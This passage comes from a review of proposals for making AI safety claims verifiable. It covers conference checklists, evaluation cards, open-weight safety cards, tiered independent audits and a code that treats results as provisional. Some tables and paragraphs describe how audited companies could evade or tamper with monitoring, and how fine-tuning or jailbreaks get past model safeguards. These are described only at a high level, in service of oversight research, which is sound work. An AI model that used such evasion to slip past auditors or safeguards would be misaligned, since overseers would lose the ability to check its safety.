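An invented paper illustrates the process. It claims that a model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The panel finds the claim adequately supported but lists three gaps. One is that the automated grader disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample of 200 prompts, which the threshold calculation didn't allow for.

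If the same rate held for the whole test, about 190 verdicts would be in doubt. The claim could still hold if the model was far below the threshold, but perhaps not if it was close, and the example doesn't specify how far below it was. A real panel would need to state the distance, because otherwise readers would be trusting the panel instead of the lab.

The plan needs no panel in its first year, when NeurIPS would add five questions to its checklist. Most authors would finish in minutes by answering that their paper makes no safety claims. The others might need several hours, which even a small team could manage. From the third year, accepted papers would carry a label showing how far others could check their claims.

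Vishwarupe and colleagues don't report testing any part of this plan. It also wouldn't affect Heron's sentence on a launch page or in a system card, where companies make many of their most important safety claims. They reply that labs want the prestige of peer review and so submit their best technical work to NeurIPS. That incentive may be enough to change research papers, but a lab doesn't need a conference's approval to release a model.

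### Whether the most important claims are the hardest to check

Vishwarupe and colleagues base their case on what they call an "evidential inversion", in which the most consequential safety claims are often the least reproducible. They rate the reproducibility of five kinds of claim, including ordinary machine-learning results such as image recognition scores ("high"), safety test results such as a HarmBench pass rate ("low"), and a model card's conclusions about risks to society ("near zero").

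These ratings are their own judgement. They drew on the Foundation Model Transparency Index and the Future of Life Institute's index, but both grade companies, not kinds of claim. To test the thesis, someone would have to sample claims of each kind and try to reproduce them.

Some evidence supports the lower end of the scale. Developers rarely publish the protocols for expert tests on weapons, and Mahule found that safety claims had weaker support than other claims, though support is not the same as reproducibility. The upper end looks too generous, since Hicsonmez and colleagues found that many ordinary papers have no public code. The thesis is probably right about the direction of the difference, but the ratings may overstate its size.

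The ratings also don't distinguish between whether others can repeat a test and whether its result supports the conclusion. A pass rate on the public test HarmBench gets a "low" rating, although others could repeat the test if the developer reported the exact settings. The scope statement and the limits on conclusions address unsupported conclusions, so they would be useful even if the inversion turned out to be mild.

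### Templates for describing tests

Other researchers have designed templates for reporting tests. These don't limit what a developer may conclude, but they make missing details easier to notice.

In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for describing chemical and biological tests in the reports that accompany AI models. It would be relevant to Heron's 300 requests only if they concerned chemistry or biology. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, notes that STREAM doesn't cover registering a plan before the test or independent attempts to disprove the result. A developer could therefore follow the standard and still be the only one to have tested its claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues designed their inventory to fit with STREAM, but they don't say how many developers follow STREAM.

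*EvalCards* proposes a short table for any general-purpose model. Developers list each score with the test's name, the scoring method and the prompting method. They also list the languages they tested, which may be far fewer than the model supports. A separate section lists outside risk assessments, each with the assessor's name and a link. Developers should also publish a way to challenge their claims, with deadlines for their replies.

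Heron's developer would enter a 100% refusal rate on test X and leave the section on outside assessments blank. The table has no space for "robust to misuse", though the developer could still make that claim in the paragraph above.

*EvalCards* fills in its table for three existing models from public documents. It found one safety score for the open model OLMo 2, an average over six datasets with no breakdown, and no safety results for Qwen3-4B-Base. Google's launch post for Gemini Flash 2.0 mentioned a review by a safety committee but gave no concrete findings. The section on outside assessments was blank for all three models. The format makes omissions visible, but the paper says its usefulness to developers and readers still has to be tested.

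### A safety card for open weights

The safety card that Chae and colleagues designed for open-weight models suits Heron's sentence particularly well. One table has separate rows for direct harmful requests, paraphrased requests, role-play, conversations that escalate over several turns, and jailbreaks. If the 300 requests were all direct, Heron's developer could fill in only the first row. The developer would also report the size of the test, its date, and whether people or a language model graded the answers.

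Further down the card, developers state whether they have confirmed that fine-tuning can get past the model's safeguards, and how much effort this takes. They also list what they haven't tested. Anyone who modifies the model has to update or replace the card, since the original results no longer apply.

Much of the card covers a model's heritage, meaning the other models that influenced its training. If Heron learned to refuse by imitating another company's model, it may have copied that model's weaknesses too. A customer who knew this could test Heron with attacks that had worked on the other model.

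Chae and colleagues make the section for benchmark results optional because they think heritage matters more than test scores. That seems the wrong priority for checking a safety claim. The card also has tick boxes such as "Resists role-play jailbreaks", which a developer could tick after trying two prompts. The tick would then be an overstated claim with even less detail than the original sentence.

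Chae and colleagues consider the objection that compulsory disclosure often fails. Legal scholars have found that privacy notices, for example, often inform hardly anyone and still cost money to produce. Chae and colleagues reply that the readers of model cards have more technical knowledge than ordinary consumers. That may be true, but the card's many fields would still be a lot of work for a small team, which would do best to start with the five rows on harmful requests and mark everything else as untested.

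They also accept that developers may report selectively, and suggest audits and checks by the sites that host models. They report no trial of the card.

Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard aimed at the problems found in the audit where only 21% of claims were directly verifiable. The sentence about Heron has all three main problems: "robust" and "misuse" are ambiguous, the developer hasn't explained how it counted refusals, and outsiders don't have the prompts. If the developer fixed these problems, others could repeat the test, but 300 refusals still wouldn't be enough to show that Heron is robust. Chaudhury's summary gives results for the audit but none for the standard.

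### Cards that software fills in

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation Cards* that developers have not widely adopted forms they have to fill in by hand. Unlike the similarly named *EvalCards*, their system automatically assembles cards from public data on models, tests and results. The cards show which settings are missing, how well the test is documented, whether the score came from the developer or an outsider, and whether it can be compared with other scores.

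Each score also has a full path that specifies the test section and the scoring rule, so that readers don't compare scores that measure different things. Without the path, "Heron scored 100% on test X" might refer to one section of the test or to all of it, and the score might count only outright refusals or any harmless answer.

This is the only reporting tool here with large-scale results. Reuel and colleagues applied it to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 scores, covering abilities of all kinds.

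| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Combinations of model, test and scoring rule that lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
| Documentation available for the median benchmark | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Cases where several organisations reported the same measure and their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold | 51.9% |

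The first figure is less favorable than the one on the project's website, where 22% of results include every relevant detail. The website counts results instead of combinations, and the data may also have changed. By either figure, most published scores lack details needed to check them. Developers left out more than outsiders did. Where both had reported on the same thing, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings and developers had filled in none.

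For Heron, the card would show that only the developer had reported the score and that some settings were missing. The software can't supply those settings or judge whether 300 prompts are enough. But the software costs a small team almost nothing, and even a partly filled card is useful, so it is the best answer among these proposals to the objection about cost.

Any of these templates could become a formality if nobody checks the entries. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which discusses this problem for rules about training data, argues that existing privacy and consumer agencies probably lack the AI expertise to investigate misleading disclosures. It therefore advises against requiring unverifiable disclosures unless lawmakers also set up a way to check them. The same advice applies to safety cards.

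### Audits with a stated level of confidence

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine a company's safety claims using information the public can't see. The lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former policy chief at OpenAI who founded the nonprofit AVERI. AVERI promotes audits and helps set standards for them but doesn't carry them out, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*.

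Each audit would have one of four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much confidence to place in it.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What auditors could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model through an API, with filters on or off | They found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
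| 2. Moderate | Months; deeper access to key systems, internal documents and staff | They reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release process | Problems in systems they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | The company ran no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
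| 4. Very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

An auditor working at the first level might write, "In three weeks of testing through the API, we found no reliable way to get harmful help from Heron." This is a far weaker claim than "robust to misuse", even though three weeks of expert testing is much better evidence than 300 prompts.

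Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can reach a correct conclusion about one system that doesn't hold for the whole company. Heron's public version might be well protected while the company gives one large customer a version without filters. The company might also change a filter the week after the audit. They therefore want auditors to list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and to stop relying on the conclusion when those conditions change. Higher audit levels cover more of the company, including models that only its staff use.

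Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that the first level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, the second $1 million or more, and the other two several million dollars a year. The leading labs could easily afford this. A university group couldn't, but the proposal is for companies whose systems are no more than a year behind the best available. It recommends the first level for all of these companies and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

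In January 2026, they reported that early pilots at the first level had taken place. They expected the second level to become feasible by mid-2026 if people invested in protecting companies' secrets and standardising methods. They thought the third might be possible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

Auditors who depend on a company for payment have a reason to please it. The first level only requires auditors to make standard disclosures about conflicts of interest, while the third requires someone other than the audited company to pay. Concordia's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 wouldn't meet the third level's rule, because DeepSeek paid for it. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that details like these belong with the results, because an evaluation's circumstances shape its findings as well as its technical methods do.

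Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses them access without an adequate reason. This goes further than the restricted tier proposed for NeurIPS, where authors who can't share their evidence are only barred from making a strong claim.

The proposal would let companies fix problems before the auditors publish. This is good for safety, but it could give readers too favorable an impression, because a clean report wouldn't show whether Heron was sound from the start or had failed badly before the company fixed it. Readers would learn more if auditors also reported their initial findings.

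### Provisional until others have attacked it

In July 2026, Navaie proposed a code of eight research principles that would treat safety results as provisional until they have survived attempts to break them. The code would require more as the stakes rise. Researchers exploring an idea would mainly have to label guesses as guesses and keep a list of uncertainties. Those claiming that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic failure would also need an independent team to repeat or attack the work. A claim used to justify a release would have to satisfy all eight principles.

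Heron's developer is using the claim "robust to misuse" to justify a release, so it would have to meet the full set of requirements. It would have to report failed tests as well as successful ones, explain what the result does and doesn't imply, and get outsiders to attack Heron. Until outsiders had done so, the claim would be provisional at best.

The history of TAR, the safeguard for open-weight models, supports this approach. A retest by Qi and colleagues led TAR's developers to narrow their claim. A provisional label on the first version would have warned readers before that happened.

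But a single attack by outsiders is a weak test, since its value depends on the attackers' skill. Under Navaie's code, authors commission the hostile replication themselves, so they could choose a team that is unlikely to succeed. A provisional label is also little help once a model's weights are public, so open-weight models need to be attacked before release.

Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure for hazardous details. Researchers can publish everything, publish with redactions, share material with vetted outsiders, or delay publication until the risk has fallen. A committee chooses the level and publishes its members' names, the kinds of material it is withholding, and a date or condition for reconsidering. It therefore has to review its decisions to withhold material, which is a useful addition to the NeurIPS tiers. However, the committee can have as few as three members, including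 the lead researcher, who could have a large say in hiding their own evidence.

To discourage gaming, conferences and funders would check a random sample of papers and choose by lottery which major claims outsiders must verify. Authors would publish digital fingerprints of their files so nobody could change the evidence unnoticed. Navaie concedes that well-funded organisations could still produce convincing but hollow paperwork.

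Navaie tried out parts of the approach in a pilot of ten published alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an audit or an outside attack on its central claim. The sample is small and Navaie coded it alone, but the true share of alignment papers that cite such evidence is probably still below 28%. Nine of the ten had a substantial discussion of limitations. This suggests that researchers are already fairly willing to add caveats, and that the field lacks people testing each other's results.

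In a second exercise, Navaie scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each of the eight principles. Another person scored three of them, and the two sets of scores agreed well (0.79 on a version of kappa), though this covers only 24 scores. Navaie writes that independent verification scored "near zero across all groups audited", but this is overstated. The paper's own table shows averages of 0.75 or 1 in three of the four groups, and zero only for the two papers on red-teaming and safety evaluation. Structured accounting for uncertainty did score zero in every group. Readers can check these claims because the paper includes the scores.

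No conference, funder or lab has yet tried the whole code, and Navaie says people should treat it as a proposal until one does. A lab that adopted it alone would bear costs that its competitors didn't, so Navaie suggests that conferences and regulators make parts of it compulsory, and that funders set aside 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. Small teams would gain most from these grants. If Heron's developer were a small team, it would neither have to pay for the attack on its model nor get to choose the attackers.
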